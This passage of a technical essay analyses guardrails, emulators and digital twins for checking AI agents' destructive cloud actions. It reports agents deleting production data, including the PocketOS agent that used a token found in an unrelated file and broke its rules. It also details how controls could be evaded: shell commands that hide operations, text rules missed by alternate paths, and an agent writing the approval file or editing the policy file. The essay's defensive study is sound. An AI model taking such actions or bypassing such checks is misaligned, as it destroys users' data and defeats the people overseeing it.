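| A wrapped database tool | The deletion request | The tool call | The deletion request, if the proxy can decrypt it | The deletion request |
| An AWS command in the shell | A shell command | The text of the command | The deletion request, if the proxy can decrypt it | The deletion request; without the broker, the command has no credential |
| A Python script | A shell command | The command that starts the script | The deletion request, if the proxy can decrypt it | The deletion request; without the broker, the script has no credential |
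| A cloud function with its own role | The call that starts the function | The call that starts the function | The request to start the function | The request to start the function |

The shell is the largest gap in Shadow Executor's wrapper. Its *Claude Code Integration* translates every shell command into the service `bash` and the operation `execute`. If the agent deletes a database with AWS's command-line program, the policy engine never receives the words `rds` or `DeleteDBInstance`, so SE-001 does not match and the command runs by default. The wrapper would also have let through the `terraform destroy` command that deleted the DataTalks.Club platform.

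A rule could in principle search the command's text. Some of the published examples do this with a `parameters` field, but that field isn't in the policy engine's list of match fields. In the integration's demo output, a rule for files under `/prod/` blocks the deletion of `/tmp/production-data`, which is not under `/prod/`. The rule also matches on the operation `rm`, although the translation would have produced `execute`. These may be documentation errors, but a user would have to test the integration before trusting it with a real credential.

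The agent may also be able to tamper with the wrapper's controls. The policy file is in the project folder, which a coding agent can usually edit. When a rule requires human approval, the tool pauses the agent until someone writes `{"status": "APPROVED"}` into a file in the user's home directory. A background process the agent started earlier could write that line. Another file in the home directory has a setting that turns the whole tool off. Meeting Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof would mean keeping all of these files under an account the agent cannot use.

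Prempti is a coding-agent hook from the team behind Falco, a security monitor for containers and servers. According to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), when Prempti is used with Claude Code, it sends the details of each tool call to Falco's rule engine before the call runs, and the engine returns allow, deny or ask. The rules can check the text of a shell command and the path of a file, but Prempti does not simulate anything. By default it denies access to `~/.aws/`, a folder that can contain AWS credentials.

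Text rules are easy to get around. CNCF's example rule is meant to stop the agent from piping downloaded code directly to a shell, and it checks for strings such as `| bash` and `|bash`. This rule alone would miss a command ending in `| /bin/bash`, which does the same thing but contains none of the listed strings. Programs that the agent writes itself are a bigger problem, because Prempti checks the tool calls that the agent declares and does not monitor what the resulting programs do. If the agent compiles and runs a program, the hook receives the compile command and then `./main`, whatever the program does. Prempti is not a sandbox, so CNCF recommends using it alongside one, together with system hardening.

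A network proxy checks the traffic a program sends, whether the request came from a tool, a shell command or a script. If it understands the protocol, it can also avoid some text-matching mistakes. The documentation of hoop.dev, which makes an access gateway, gives the example of `SELECT 'DROP TABLE customers'`. This query only returns text, but a rule that searches for `DROP TABLE` would deny it, while a rule based on the operation would classify it as a read. However, a proxy can only check traffic that passes through it, so one that checks only database queries would miss a request to AWS to delete the whole database server.

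A broker prevents the agent from calling AWS directly by being the only one to hold the credential. In the setup hoop.dev describes, a component near the target system holds the credentials, and the planning agent never sees them.

A broker can still miss an indirect deletion. AWS Lambda, for example, runs a customer's code on demand under a role assigned to that code. Suppose the broker allows the agent to start a clean-up function that deletes old databases. The broker receives only the request to run the function, and the deletion happens later inside AWS under the function's role. To catch the deletion, the broker would need information about what the function does. A good simulation would reveal it, which a rule about operation names cannot do.

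### How closely the local simulation matches AWS

Visus Agent Sandbox describes its local simulation of file storage as "Full", RDS databases as "Mock" and permission evaluation as "Best-effort". Its fidelity matrix lists 90 per cent for deleting an RDS database, 70 per cent for changing a database's settings and 60 per cent for attaching a policy to a user. The overall figure for the local simulation is 60 to 80 per cent, although every listed operation on file storage and on DynamoDB, another AWS database service, has at least 80 per cent.

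The developer supplied all of these figures, and the matrix doesn't show what they are percentages of. "90 per cent" could be the share of request options the simulator supports, or the share of test requests for which it gave the same answer as AWS. The page includes code for comparing a simulated operation with a real one, but no results from such a comparison.

Even a carefully measured average accuracy could hide the most harmful errors. If the simulator correctly predicted the results of nine database deletions out of ten, it would score 90 per cent, even if the one it got wrong would also delete the automated backups. Anyone who wants to use the simulator as a safety check needs to know the proportion of harmful actions that it wrongly predicts to be harmless.

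The simulator's documented gaps affect the consequences that a policy rule would have to check. The RDS mock has no real database engine behind it, so it can't show which applications would lose their connections. The simulator only partly supports automated backups. It can run Lambda functions written for Node.js but not for Python, so it could not test a Python clean-up function.

The emulator is particularly weak on permissions because it records new policies but does not enforce them. Suppose an agent gives itself administrator rights and then deletes a database. In the real account, the deletion may succeed only because of the new rights. The emulator would accept the deletion either way, so it could not show that the permission change was the dangerous step.

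Even an emulator that reproduced AWS's behaviour perfectly would need a copy of the customer's infrastructure. `simulateAction`, the function that runs a simulation, takes only the proposed action as an argument. A fresh emulator has no record of `prod-customer-data` or the services that use it, so somebody has to load that information and keep it up to date. Without it, an accurate emulator would return an error because the database doesn't exist there, and a simple mock might report a successful deletion for any name. In the notation *M*(*s*, *a*), the state *s* would be wrong in both cases.

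The Visus page also claims that the free local version catches "80%+ of accidental errors". It doesn't describe a set of errors used to test this, and there appears to be no independent evaluation of the tool under either name. The developer's FAQ recommends the local version for development and staging, but advises caution in production.

ToolEmu, an earlier research system from 2023, used a language model instead of a separate emulator for each service. The model read an agent's tool call and wrote a plausible reply, so researchers could look for dangerous behaviour without building the tools. Such replies are useful for testing how an agent behaves in many invented situations, but much less useful for deciding on a live request, because a plausible answer about a database may have nothing to do with what the real database contains.

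### Rehearsal in a temporary cloud account

The developer planned to replace the local emulator with real AWS services, and the documentation scheduled this version for the third quarter of 2026. The tool would create temporary resources in an isolated AWS account, carry out the agent's request there and then remove them. The fidelity matrix lists 95 to 99 per cent fidelity for this version, but this is a target rather than a measured result, since the project's home page includes "99% fidelity for all AWS services" among the features still to be built.

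Using real services would remove most of the errors in *M*, since AWS would process the request itself. The errors in *s* would remain. For example, the cost estimate for databases assumes a "micro" instance, one of the smallest that AWS offers. Deleting an empty database would only confirm that AWS accepts the request. Visus also promises a real snapshot of the database in its paid version, which would include the data. To find out which applications would fail, the tool would also have to copy the applications and send them realistic traffic.

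Copying takes time and money. The matrix lists estimates of 10 to 50 cents for each database simulation and 10 to 30 seconds for creating a database. The time looks optimistic for a database with data in it, since Grigorev's nightly job takes 20 to 30 minutes to create one from a backup. An agent could wait that long before a rare and dangerous deletion, but not before every request. The operator could keep a copy running continuously, which would be faster but would cost more, and the copy would gradually diverge from production.

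Yang and colleagues propose using such rehearsals earlier, while the agent is still working out what to do. Once the agent found a method that worked in the test account, it would write it as a program in symbolic rules. Other software could then verify or test the program and compare it with formal versions of the organisation's policies before it ran in production. Checking the whole sequence of steps could catch a permission change that prepares for a deletion. They also suggest building simulated "cloud gyms" that imitate resources, functions and even billing, because practising on a real cloud is expensive and risky. They did not build or evaluate either proposal.

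A rehearsal in a real account needs that account to be separate from production. It also needs its own credential with no access to production, because a rehearsal that reached the production database would cause the loss it was meant to prevent. If a copied application keeps its production settings, it can also affect real users. For example, a test copy of an online shop could send real emails or charge real customers.

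The developer planned a third version for the last quarter of 2026, using "Real AWS with rollback", and claims 100 per cent fidelity for it. The developer recommends this version for high-stakes work such as migrating a production database. If the tool runs the action on the production system and then reverses it, the prediction will be accurate because the action has already happened. That may be acceptable for a setting that is easy to change back, but not for a destructive operation, which has no dependable rollback.

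## The PocketOS deletion: a direct request with a token found on disk

Shadow Executor can only check requests that pass through it. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted a company's production database by sending the cloud provider a request from a shell, using a credential the company had created for a different job.

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X. The provider, Railway, gave its account on 29 April in Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane and Abdelwahab agree on what the agent sent, but disagree about the token's scope and what happened to the backups.

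### The request

On Friday 24 April, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and, according to Crane, decided on its own to fix this by deleting a Railway volume. It needed an API token, Railway's form of credential, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which customers reach a service.

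The agent used `curl`, a general program for sending web requests, to send Railway's API one instruction:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

In GraphQL, the query language of Railway's API, a mutation is a request that changes something. This one contained a volume's identifier but did not mention production. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds.

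When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume's identifier. A model composes such an explanation afterwards, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, but the mistake it describes is plausible. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume as it exists in one environment, and `volumeDelete` takes the identifier of the volume. If staging and production each had an instance of the same volume, the request could have deleted both. The agent may also have picked the production volume by mistake. Crane and Abdelwahab do not establish which happened.

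The agent was given written safety rules, and Crane says it broke them. One rule the agent quoted forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, so the rule's wording did not cover a request to Railway. The agent also quoted a rule against guessing, which did apply. Crane concludes that rules in a system prompt are only advisory, and that the provider should enforce limits through its API and tokens.

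### What the token allowed

Crane writes that nobody can limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, and that every token is "effectively root", with an administrator's full rights. Abdelwahab answers that Railway already offered narrower tokens and that this one was an account token, the broadest type. He accepts that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the job required.

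Railway's *Public API* describes four types of token. The last column of this table works out what each would have meant for PocketOS.

| Token | What it reaches | Could it have deleted the production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything the user can access | Yes; Abdelwahab says the agent used this type |
| Workspace | One workspace | Yes, if that workspace held the production project |
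| Project | One environment in one project | Not if it was for staging; unclear if it was for production |
| OAuth | Whatever a user approves for an outside application | Only if the approval covered it |

The command is consistent with Abdelwahab's description. It sent the token in an `Authorization: Bearer` header, which is used for account, workspace and OAuth tokens. Project tokens need a different header.

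Crane was therefore wrong that Railway had no way to limit a token to an environment, but his claim that tokens could not be limited to certain operations was better supported. Railway's description of the three token types that users can create in its dashboard does not mention a choice of permitted operations. Railway says elsewhere that project tokens "can only perform deployment-related actions", but its examples, deploying code and viewing logs, do not show whether such a token can delete a volume. A customer, mariocodesforfun, had earlier started a forum thread to ask about read-only access, and another customer in the thread asked for read-only tokens specifically for AI agents.

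### The backups and the recovery

According to Crane, Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they disappeared with it, and the most recent backup he could recover was three months old. Abdelwahab writes that the API request set off a cascading delete, which removes a record and those that depend on it. He says this made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. Railway also keeps what he calls disaster backups at another site, even for customers who haven't set up backups.

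Railway's documentation supports Crane on what a customer could expect. Its *Backups* page warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and describes the backups as copy-on-write, meaning that a backup shares unchanged data with the original. That fits Crane's complaint that they were snapshots, too close to the original to survive its loss. The page does not mention the disaster backups. Both accounts may be accurate, because Crane was describing the copies he could reach and Abdelwahab was describing those Railway's staff could reach.

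Crane restarted the service from the three-month-old backup. He spent Saturday helping rental businesses reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails while their customers were arriving to collect cars. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. On 27 April he posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). Abdelwahab confirms that the customer has all the data, though he does not say which copy Railway used. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports that the chief executive helped restore the data within an hour, but that cannot mean within an hour of the deletion.

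The deletion was destructive in the sense used here, because PocketOS could not reverse it and waited about three days for someone else to do so. Customers could not count on Railway's help, either. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, reported using the same `volumeDelete` request to remove one of two conflicting volumes and deleting the one with the production data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The employee did not mention any disaster backup but explained that volumes deleted in the dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, so at least one employee knew before the PocketOS incident that the API lacked this protection.

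### A wrapper around the agent's tools

Railway runs an MCP server with a fixed set of tools, and a developer could have wrapped each one. Those wrappers would have made no difference, because the agent sent its request from the shell. A wrapper on the shell would have received the request, but Shadow Executor's shell wrapper would not have classified it as a deletion. A rule that searched for the word `volumeDelete` would have caught this command, but not the same request inside a script.

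According to documentation Crane quotes, Cursor has its own guardrails that can stop shell commands from destroying production environments. He doesn't explain why they failed here, or say whether he had allowed the agent to run shell commands without approval. An approval prompt might have helped, since a person who had asked for a routine staging task would have had reason to question any deletion. But the prompt would have shown only a volume identifier, so the reviewer would have had to look up which volume it was.

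A credential broker would not have been enough either, because the agent could still have used the token in the file. Anyone who sets up a broker also has to remove old tokens from every file the agent can read. Crane writes that he would never have stored this token if he had known what it could do.

### What an emulator would have needed to know

Shadow Executor's local simulation imitates AWS, so someone would first have had to build a Railway emulator. A simple one would have shown that `volumeDelete` removes the volume, which the agent already expected. To expose the harm, the emulator would also have had to model production's dependence on the volume and the fact that deleting it would delete the backups.

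In the notation *M*(*s*, *a*), the link to production is part of *s*, the present state. Railway's API could have supplied this information, since it has read requests that list a project's volumes, look up a volume's instance in a particular environment, and list that instance's backups. A checking program could have made those requests before the deletion and applied a rule against deleting any volume that production uses. This would have been enough to stop the agent without an emulator.

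The loss of the backups is part of *M*, the model of how Railway behaves. Crane learned of it only afterwards, so he would probably have left it out of a model he wrote himself. The model also had to distinguish between deleting a volume through the dashboard and deleting it with a direct request. If it had been based on the dashboard's behaviour, it would have predicted a deletion that the customer could undo for 48 hours, and a rule that blocks only irreversible actions would have let the request through.

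An emulator could also have overestimated the damage. If it hadn't modeled Railway's disaster backups, it would have predicted permanent loss, but Railway recovered the data. For a safety check, this is the better mistake because it leads to an unnecessary refusal rather than lost data.

### A token limited to domains

If the token had allowed only changes to domains, Railway would have refused the request regardless of which program sent it, what the agent believed about staging, or whether anyone had an accurate model of the backups.

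It is less clear that Crane could have created such a token. Abdelwahab writes that "the right scope existed", but the documentation describes no token for domains alone. A project token covers one environment. If the domains belonged to production services, Crane would have needed a token for production, where the database also was. That token would have protected the database only if Railway stops project tokens from deleting volumes, and the documentation doesn't make clear whether it does. A staging token should have protected the production volume, but Crane could not have used it for those domains.

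Crane could have worked around this by inviting a second user with a restricted role and creating the token from that user's account, provided that the role could manage domains. According to a reply in the thread that mariocodesforfun started, a token inherits the access of the user who creates it. Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point makes a similar recommendation in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, saying that an agent should have its own account with the fewest permissions its work requires. The PocketOS agent had the full rights of the account behind the token.

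### Deletion with a 48-hour delay

Railway responded by making the API behave like the dashboard. According to Railway's *Changelog #0288*, published a week after the incident, a volume deleted through the API is soft-deleted for 48 hours. The customer can't use the volume during that time but can restore it. Abdelwahab writes that Railway has also delayed the deletion of the backups.

This control applies to every volume deletion, whichever program sends it and whatever the token's scope, so it does not have to recognise a dangerous request. With it, Crane could have restored the PocketOS volume that afternoon, since he contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion. His customers would have had a short outage but lost no bookings. The deletion would not have met the definition of a destructive operation.

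The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. A 48-hour delay that starts on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, before many offices reopen. For dashboard deletions, Railway emails a restoration link, which also serves as a warning.

The protection covers deleting a volume, but an agent can destroy the data without deleting the volume. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad describes losing a business's booking, customer and financial records to a command inside the database. The customer cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for the same help. The pinned reply was that Railway cannot roll back individual queries, because to Railway the volume was intact and working. Wiping a volume also falls outside the protection. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported replacing a production volume in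 May, and the reply was that a deleted volume has a 48-hour grace period but a wiped one has "no path forward".

Delaying deletion can also block new deployments. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer on Railway's free plan could not redeploy a service because the deleted volume still counted towards the plan's limits. The customer asked for a way to force the deletion. If Railway offered one through the API, an agent with a broad token could use it to bypass the delay.

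### The claim made for Visus Agent Sandbox

Visus Agent Sandbox's page is not reliable evidence of what happened at PocketOS. It says that Crane gave an agent broad permissions on AWS for database maintenance, and that the agent misread an instruction to clean up and deleted a production database there. Crane and Abdelwahab both write that the database was on Railway and that nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. The page also wrongly describes PocketOS as a maker of personal operating systems.

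The published rule would not have prevented the PocketOS incident, although the page presents the tool as a way to make that incident impossible. The rule covers only the deletion of AWS databases. The page does not list Cursor as an integration, and its plans to support other clouds include Azure and Google but not Railway. Even if a developer had connected the tool to Cursor's shell, the command would probably have matched no rule and run by default.

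A customer's own rule for `volumeDelete` might have stopped this particular command, but without any help from the simulator.

### When the test database is the real one

The PocketOS agent was supposed to be working in staging but destroyed production data. A case from July 2026 suggests that a rehearsal can cause the same confusion. It involves Prisma, a tool that manages the structure of databases through files of commands called migrations. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's own blog, explains that older versions plan a migration using a disposable "shadow database". Prisma wipes this database at the start of every run, without asking, and replays the project's past migrations in it to work out what the real database should look like. If a user enters the real database's address in the shadow database's field, planning a change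 erases the real data.

An agent reportedly wiped the production database of a developer's personal website. The evidence is second-hand. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, relies on the developer's Reddit post. According to the post, an agent running Claude Opus 5 had direct access to the production database and permission to fix its structure. It ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure, and gave the production address as the shadow database, so Prisma reset all 22 tables. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

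A policy rule that matches words such as `delete` or `reset` would have allowed this command, and a reviewer could easily have taken it for a harmless preview. With a read-only credential for production, Prisma could not have wiped the tables. A simpler check would compare the shadow database's address with a list of production addresses and block the command if the address is on the list.

Prisma 8, the new version, has no shadow database. Madden also writes that it stops a migration aimed at the wrong database, because each database has a marker recording the version of its structure, and a migration runs only from the version it was planned for. This check would not stop a migration meant for a test database from running on production if both databases were at the version the migration expects.

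Prisma plans a service for databases it hosts. It would copy the production database, apply the migration to the copy and report the result. The agent would request this test through Prisma's API without ever holding the database's address or password, so it could not run the test on the wrong database. In July, Madden described the service as coming soon.

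## GuardedAct: testing repairs on a digital twin

GuardedAct, a research system for repairing failures in cloud applications, estimates how much damage a proposed repair would do and uses that estimate to decide whether to run it. Shadow Executor also runs a simulation but doesn't use the result in its decision. Cai, Yu and colleagues tested GuardedAct in a September 2026 preprint, *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, by breaking a demonstration application in five ways and letting a language model propose the repairs.

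Refusing a request would have done very little harm at DataTalks.Club or PocketOS. GuardedAct, however, works on an application that is already failing, so a check that delays or refuses a good repair prolongs the outage.

### A replica made of stubs

A digital twin is a replica of one customer's services and the connections between them, whereas an emulator such as LocalStack imitates AWS for any customer. Gao, Li and Hammar (2026), in *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, trace the idea to manufacturing and aviation, where a replica runs alongside a physical process so operators can monitor its condition. They write that in computer security, a twin can either emulate a system, reproducing its functions and timing closely enough to run real commands, or simulate it, modelling only a few aspects and using far fewer resources.

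GuardedAct's twin is closer to a simulation. It is designed for applications built from microservices, small programs that each do one job and call one another over a network. The twin replaces each microservice with a stub, a placeholder that replays the service's measurements from the last five minutes instead of doing its work. A dependency graph, a map of which services rely on which, connects the stubs.

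A repair begins when another program supplies a diagnosis of the failure. GuardedAct gives the diagnosis, the dependency graph and the recent measurements to a language model, which returns a ranked list of candidate repairs. The model can choose from only five types:

- restarting a service
- draining it, which means sending it no new work so that it can finish what it has
- shifting its traffic elsewhere
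- limiting the rate of requests it accepts
- rolling its configuration back to an earlier version

In GuardedAct, the model names a repair and a target instead of writing a shell command. This avoids a problem that Shadow Executor and Prempti have, which is that the text of a shell command may not show what it does.

The simulator applies each candidate repair to the target's stub and works out the effects on connected services over 60 simulated seconds. For each service it records the change in latency (how long requests take), errors and throughput. Cai and colleagues chose the five-minute and 60-second windows by trying different settings on past incidents. They do not give the simulator's rule for how trouble in one service affects the next, although the prediction depends on it. Measurements from before a restart may contain no information about how other services behave during one.

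### The blast-radius sum

A service counts as degraded if its error rate rises by more than 5 percentage points, or if its 99th-percentile latency rises by more than 50 per cent. This latency is the time within which 99 out of 100 requests finish. GuardedAct adds up the degradation to get a number for the blast radius:

*B*(*a*) = Σ *w*(*s*) · *p*(*s* | *a*)

The sum covers every service *s* within three steps of the target in the dependency graph. The weight *w*(*s*) is the service's request rate, scaled between 0 and 1, and *p*(*s* | *a*) is the fraction of the 60 seconds that the service spends degraded after action *a*. Cai and colleagues stop at three steps because less than 2 per cent of the total degradation in a pilot study occurred beyond that distance.

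Suppose an online shop's `orders` service is slow and the model proposes restarting it. In the simulation, the restart degrades the storefront, which has a weight of 0.8, for 15 of the 60 seconds, adding 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. It also degrades the customer email service, which has a weight of 0.2, for 30 seconds, adding 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. If the restart affects nothing else, its blast radius is 0.30.

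### Rollback confidence

GuardedAct combines this number with a score for how easily someone could reverse the repair. The result is the rollback confidence:

*RC*(*a*) = 1 − (*B*(*a*) / *B*max) · (1 − *r*(*a*))

Here *B*max is the largest blast radius among the candidates for the current incident, and *r*(*a*) is a fixed reversibility score between 0 and 1 for each type of repair. Cai and colleagues set these scores using 30 recovery records they had labelled by hand. GuardedAct runs a repair automatically if its rollback confidence is at least 0.6 and otherwise sends it to a person.

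Suppose the model also proposes shifting traffic away from the shop's `payments` service, with a predicted blast radius of 0.60. Restarting `orders` would do half as much damage, so the restart's confidence is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, and a person has to review it. If the predicted blast radius of the `payments` repair were 0.75 instead, the restart's confidence would rise to 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64. GuardedAct would then run the restart only because the alternative was worse, even though the restart itself would be no safer.

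Rearranging the formula shows that a repair passes when *B*/*B*max is at most 0.4/(1 − *r*). The table works this out for each type.

| Repair | Reversibility *r* | Most damage it can do and still pass, as a share of the worst candidate's | If it is the worst or only candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration rollback | 0.90 | No limit | Runs automatically |
| Rate limiting | 0.45 | 73% | Goes to a person |
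| Traffic shifting | 0.30 | 57% | Goes to a person |
| Drain | 0.20 | 50% | Goes to a person |
| Restart | 0.10 | 44% | Goes to a person |

A configuration rollback always passes because its confidence can't fall below 0.90. GuardedAct would run a rollback even if the twin predicted that it would bring down every service in the shop. A rollback could cause such an outage if the earlier configuration contained the address of a database that no longer exists.

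If the model proposes only one repair, the simulation doesn't affect the decision. That repair's blast radius is also the maximum, so the fraction equals 1 and the confidence equals *r*. A lone restart always goes to a person, even if the twin predicts almost no damage.

These problems arise because the formula compares candidates only with one another. GuardedAct also labels each repair's risk as low, medium or high by comparing its blast radius with those from 50 past incidents. The preprint's summary describes a gate that runs only low-risk actions, but the published decision rule doesn't use the label. Sending every high-risk repair to a person would stop the disastrous rollback if the twin predicted the damage correctly.

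### How much the restriction and the twin each contributed

Cai and colleagues used the social-network application from DeathStarBench, a collection of demonstration applications for research. They ran it on a Kubernetes cluster with 30 pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs containers. The five faults were an overloaded processor, a five-second delay in one service, a memory leak, an invalid rate limit, and random delays on a network link. They ran 100 trials of each fault, 500 in total.

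The researchers compared GuardedAct with three alternatives. The first let the same language model write any repair and ran it immediately. The second used a hand-written runbook that assigned a fixed repair to each fault. The third limited the model to the five repair types but had no digital twin or gate. Collateral damage is the percentage of previously unaffected services that degraded after the repair.

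| | Unrestricted model | Runbook | Five repair types only | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that recovered within five minutes | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Collateral damage | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Mean time to recovery | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Rollbacks that succeeded after a failed repair | 55.0% | 62.0% | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| Actions sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35.0% |

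Limiting the model to five types of repair cut collateral damage by 11.4 percentage points, from 25.6 to 14.2 per cent. Adding the twin and the gate cut it by another 9 points. The restriction therefore accounts for about 56 per cent of the total reduction, and it needs no model of the infrastructure. Cai and colleagues did not test the twin with an unrestricted model, so the twin's share might have been different if they had added it first.

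The restriction resembles least privilege, since it removes options the task doesn't require. But GuardedAct's own software enforces it, so a model with shell access and a broad credential could bypass the list.

Simulating a repair took 8.2 seconds on average, which is short compared with a recovery time of about a minute and far shorter than copying a real database would take. Stubs start quickly because they contain no data, but the lack of data also limits what the simulation can predict.

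GuardedAct's low collateral damage also depended on sending 35 per cent of actions to a person, while the three alternatives sent none. Cai and colleagues do not explain who reviewed these actions, how they decided, or whether the recovery time includes the wait. If it does, the mean of 61.4 seconds would leave little time for an engineer to notice, understand and respond to a request.

A fairer comparison would use a simpler gate with no twin, such as one that runs configuration rollbacks automatically and sends everything else to a person for review. If that gate led to similar damage and a similar number of reviews, the simulation would be unnecessary. Cai and colleagues also don't compare the twin's predictions with what happened when the repairs ran, so the twin's accuracy is unknown.

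The language model was roughly as capable as GPT-4, well behind the best models of 2026. A better model would probably propose fewer harmful repairs, so both the restriction and the twin would have less damage to prevent.

### Conflicting results for the gate

Cai and colleagues also removed parts of GuardedAct to measure what each contributed. Without the gate, recovery fell by 14 to 20 percentage points, which would put it at about 67 to 73 per cent, given the overall rate of 87.4 per cent. They attribute the drop to risky repairs that ran unchecked and caused further failures.

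This is hard to reconcile with the paper's results for different thresholds. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raised recovery to 94 per cent and sent only 5 per cent of actions to a person. At that setting, the gate can stop only a restart or a drain whose predicted damage is close to the worst candidate's. Removing the gate should therefore change little more, yet recovery was more than 20 points lower without it.

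A second conflict involves the version limited to five repair types, which had neither twin nor gate and recovered in 78 per cent of trials. GuardedAct without the gate should have done about equally well, because it simulated repairs but could not stop them, yet it did worse. Perhaps it ran several candidate repairs in each trial or handled failed repairs differently, but the preprint does not include these details.

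Raising the threshold to 0.9 sent 80 per cent of actions to a person and reduced recovery to 65 per cent, while the "harm rate" dropped below 2 per cent. Cai and colleagues recommend a threshold between 0.55 and 0.70, where they report a harm rate below 4 per cent. They do not define the harm rate, but it must be a different measure from collateral damage, which was 5.2 per cent for GuardedAct at 0.6.

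The broad pattern is plausible, since a stricter gate should prevent some harm but leave more failures waiting for a person. But the conflicting figures make it unclear whether the gate helps or hinders recovery. The tests that removed individual components include results only for recovery, so they do not show how much of the reduction in collateral damage came from the simulation.

### Damage the twin leaves out

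None of the five repairs deletes a database, a disk or a backup, so GuardedAct's evaluation covers service disruption but does not directly test losses like those at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS. The twin also cannot predict whether restarting a service will lose data held only in memory, because the stubs hold no data.

Adding deletion to the list would expose a gap in the formula. If an agent proposed deleting the backups of `orders-prod`, the predicted blast radius would be zero, because no customer request uses the backups and latency and error rates would stay the same. Even if nobody could restore the backups, making *r* 0, the rollback confidence would be 1, the highest possible score, and GuardedAct would run the deletion automatically.

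The formula would handle deleting the database itself better. Services that use the database would start failing within seconds, so the predicted blast radius would be large. If the deletion was also the worst candidate, the confidence would equal *r*, and a low reversibility score would send the deletion to a person. To cover both cases, the twin would need to track data and backups as well as service health, and the gate would need a rule that a good health score cannot override.

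Even for service health, the prediction depends on a complete dependency graph, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. A service missing from the graph adds nothing to the blast radius. In the shop example, if nobody had recorded that the storefront relies on `orders`, the restart's blast radius would drop from 0.30 to 0.10. With the `payments` repair still at 0.60, the restart's confidence would rise from 0.55 to 0.85, and GuardedAct would run it without asking anyone.

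A connection missing from the twin therefore makes an action look safer, which is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. At PocketOS, a twin without the link between production and the volume would have predicted no harm from the deletion.

Such gaps are likely if an operator builds the graph from recent traffic. A billing job that reads the database once a month would not appear in most samples. Even if it did, it would have almost no weight, because GuardedAct weights services by request rate. An operator could give important services a minimum weight and send a repair to a person whenever live traffic includes a connection that isn't in the graph. Neither measure would help with a connection that nobody has recorded and no recent request has used.

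The graph in the experiment described a demonstration application with 30 pods. Cai and colleagues say that the graph may be incomplete where services change rapidly, and that damage may follow a different pattern in larger systems. They also assume that the diagnosis identifies the right service. If it doesn't, GuardedAct may still stop a repair with a large predicted blast radius, but it can run a repair that targets the wrong service and does no harm in the twin.

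### Twins for responding to cyberattacks

Gao and colleagues built a more realistic twin for a different task, planning how to recover a network after an attack. Their system first uses a fast simulation to choose which server to repair next. A language model then proposes commands for that server, and the system runs them in a replica built from containers. If a command fails there, the planner never selects it. For a cloud system, they suggest making the replica from snapshots of the real components, which would include data that GuardedAct's stubs lack.

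In tests on a network of five servers under three kinds of attack, with 50 runs for each method, GuardedAct recovered the network in about 90 per cent of runs. Four leading general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each did so in less than 75 per cent. Two earlier methods based on language models, one of which planned repairs without checking them on the digital twin, succeeded in 50 to 65 per cent. The methods also differed in other ways, so the twin may not explain the whole gap.

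In all of these tests, the system rehearsed its commands on the same twin that Gao and colleagues then used to score them, so the replica and the "real" network were identical. The results suggest that rehearsal helps when the replica is accurate, but they don't measure how accurate a replica of a working company network would be. The reported recovery times also exclude the time spent planning, running the language model and checking commands on the twin.

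Sentinel-RL, another system for security teams, includes a twin that its developers have described but not evaluated. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) calls it the Response Sandbox. Before the system isolates a computer or takes another containment measure, the sandbox is supposed to use a replica of the network to predict any cascading failures. The paper's example is cutting off the only working DNS server, which translates names into network addresses. Many other machines would stop working properly without it.

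The Sentinel-RL experiments measured how quickly the system loads data, raises an alert and produces a recommendation, and how accurately it detects attackers. The median time to a recommendation was 6.33 seconds, and the breakdown of that time includes no sandbox step. The component trained to make decisions has only five actions. Four look up information and the fifth delivers a verdict, so none is a containment measure that the twin could test. Sentinel-RL's accuracy figures therefore provide no evidence that its twin works.

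### Acting first and undoing the failures

A system can avoid modelling the infrastructure by making a change, measuring the result and reversing the change if it made things worse. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, describes a repair system that works this way. The system divides the work among agents that detect a failure, diagnose it, repair it and undo unsuccessful repairs.

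It measures the severity of a failure as

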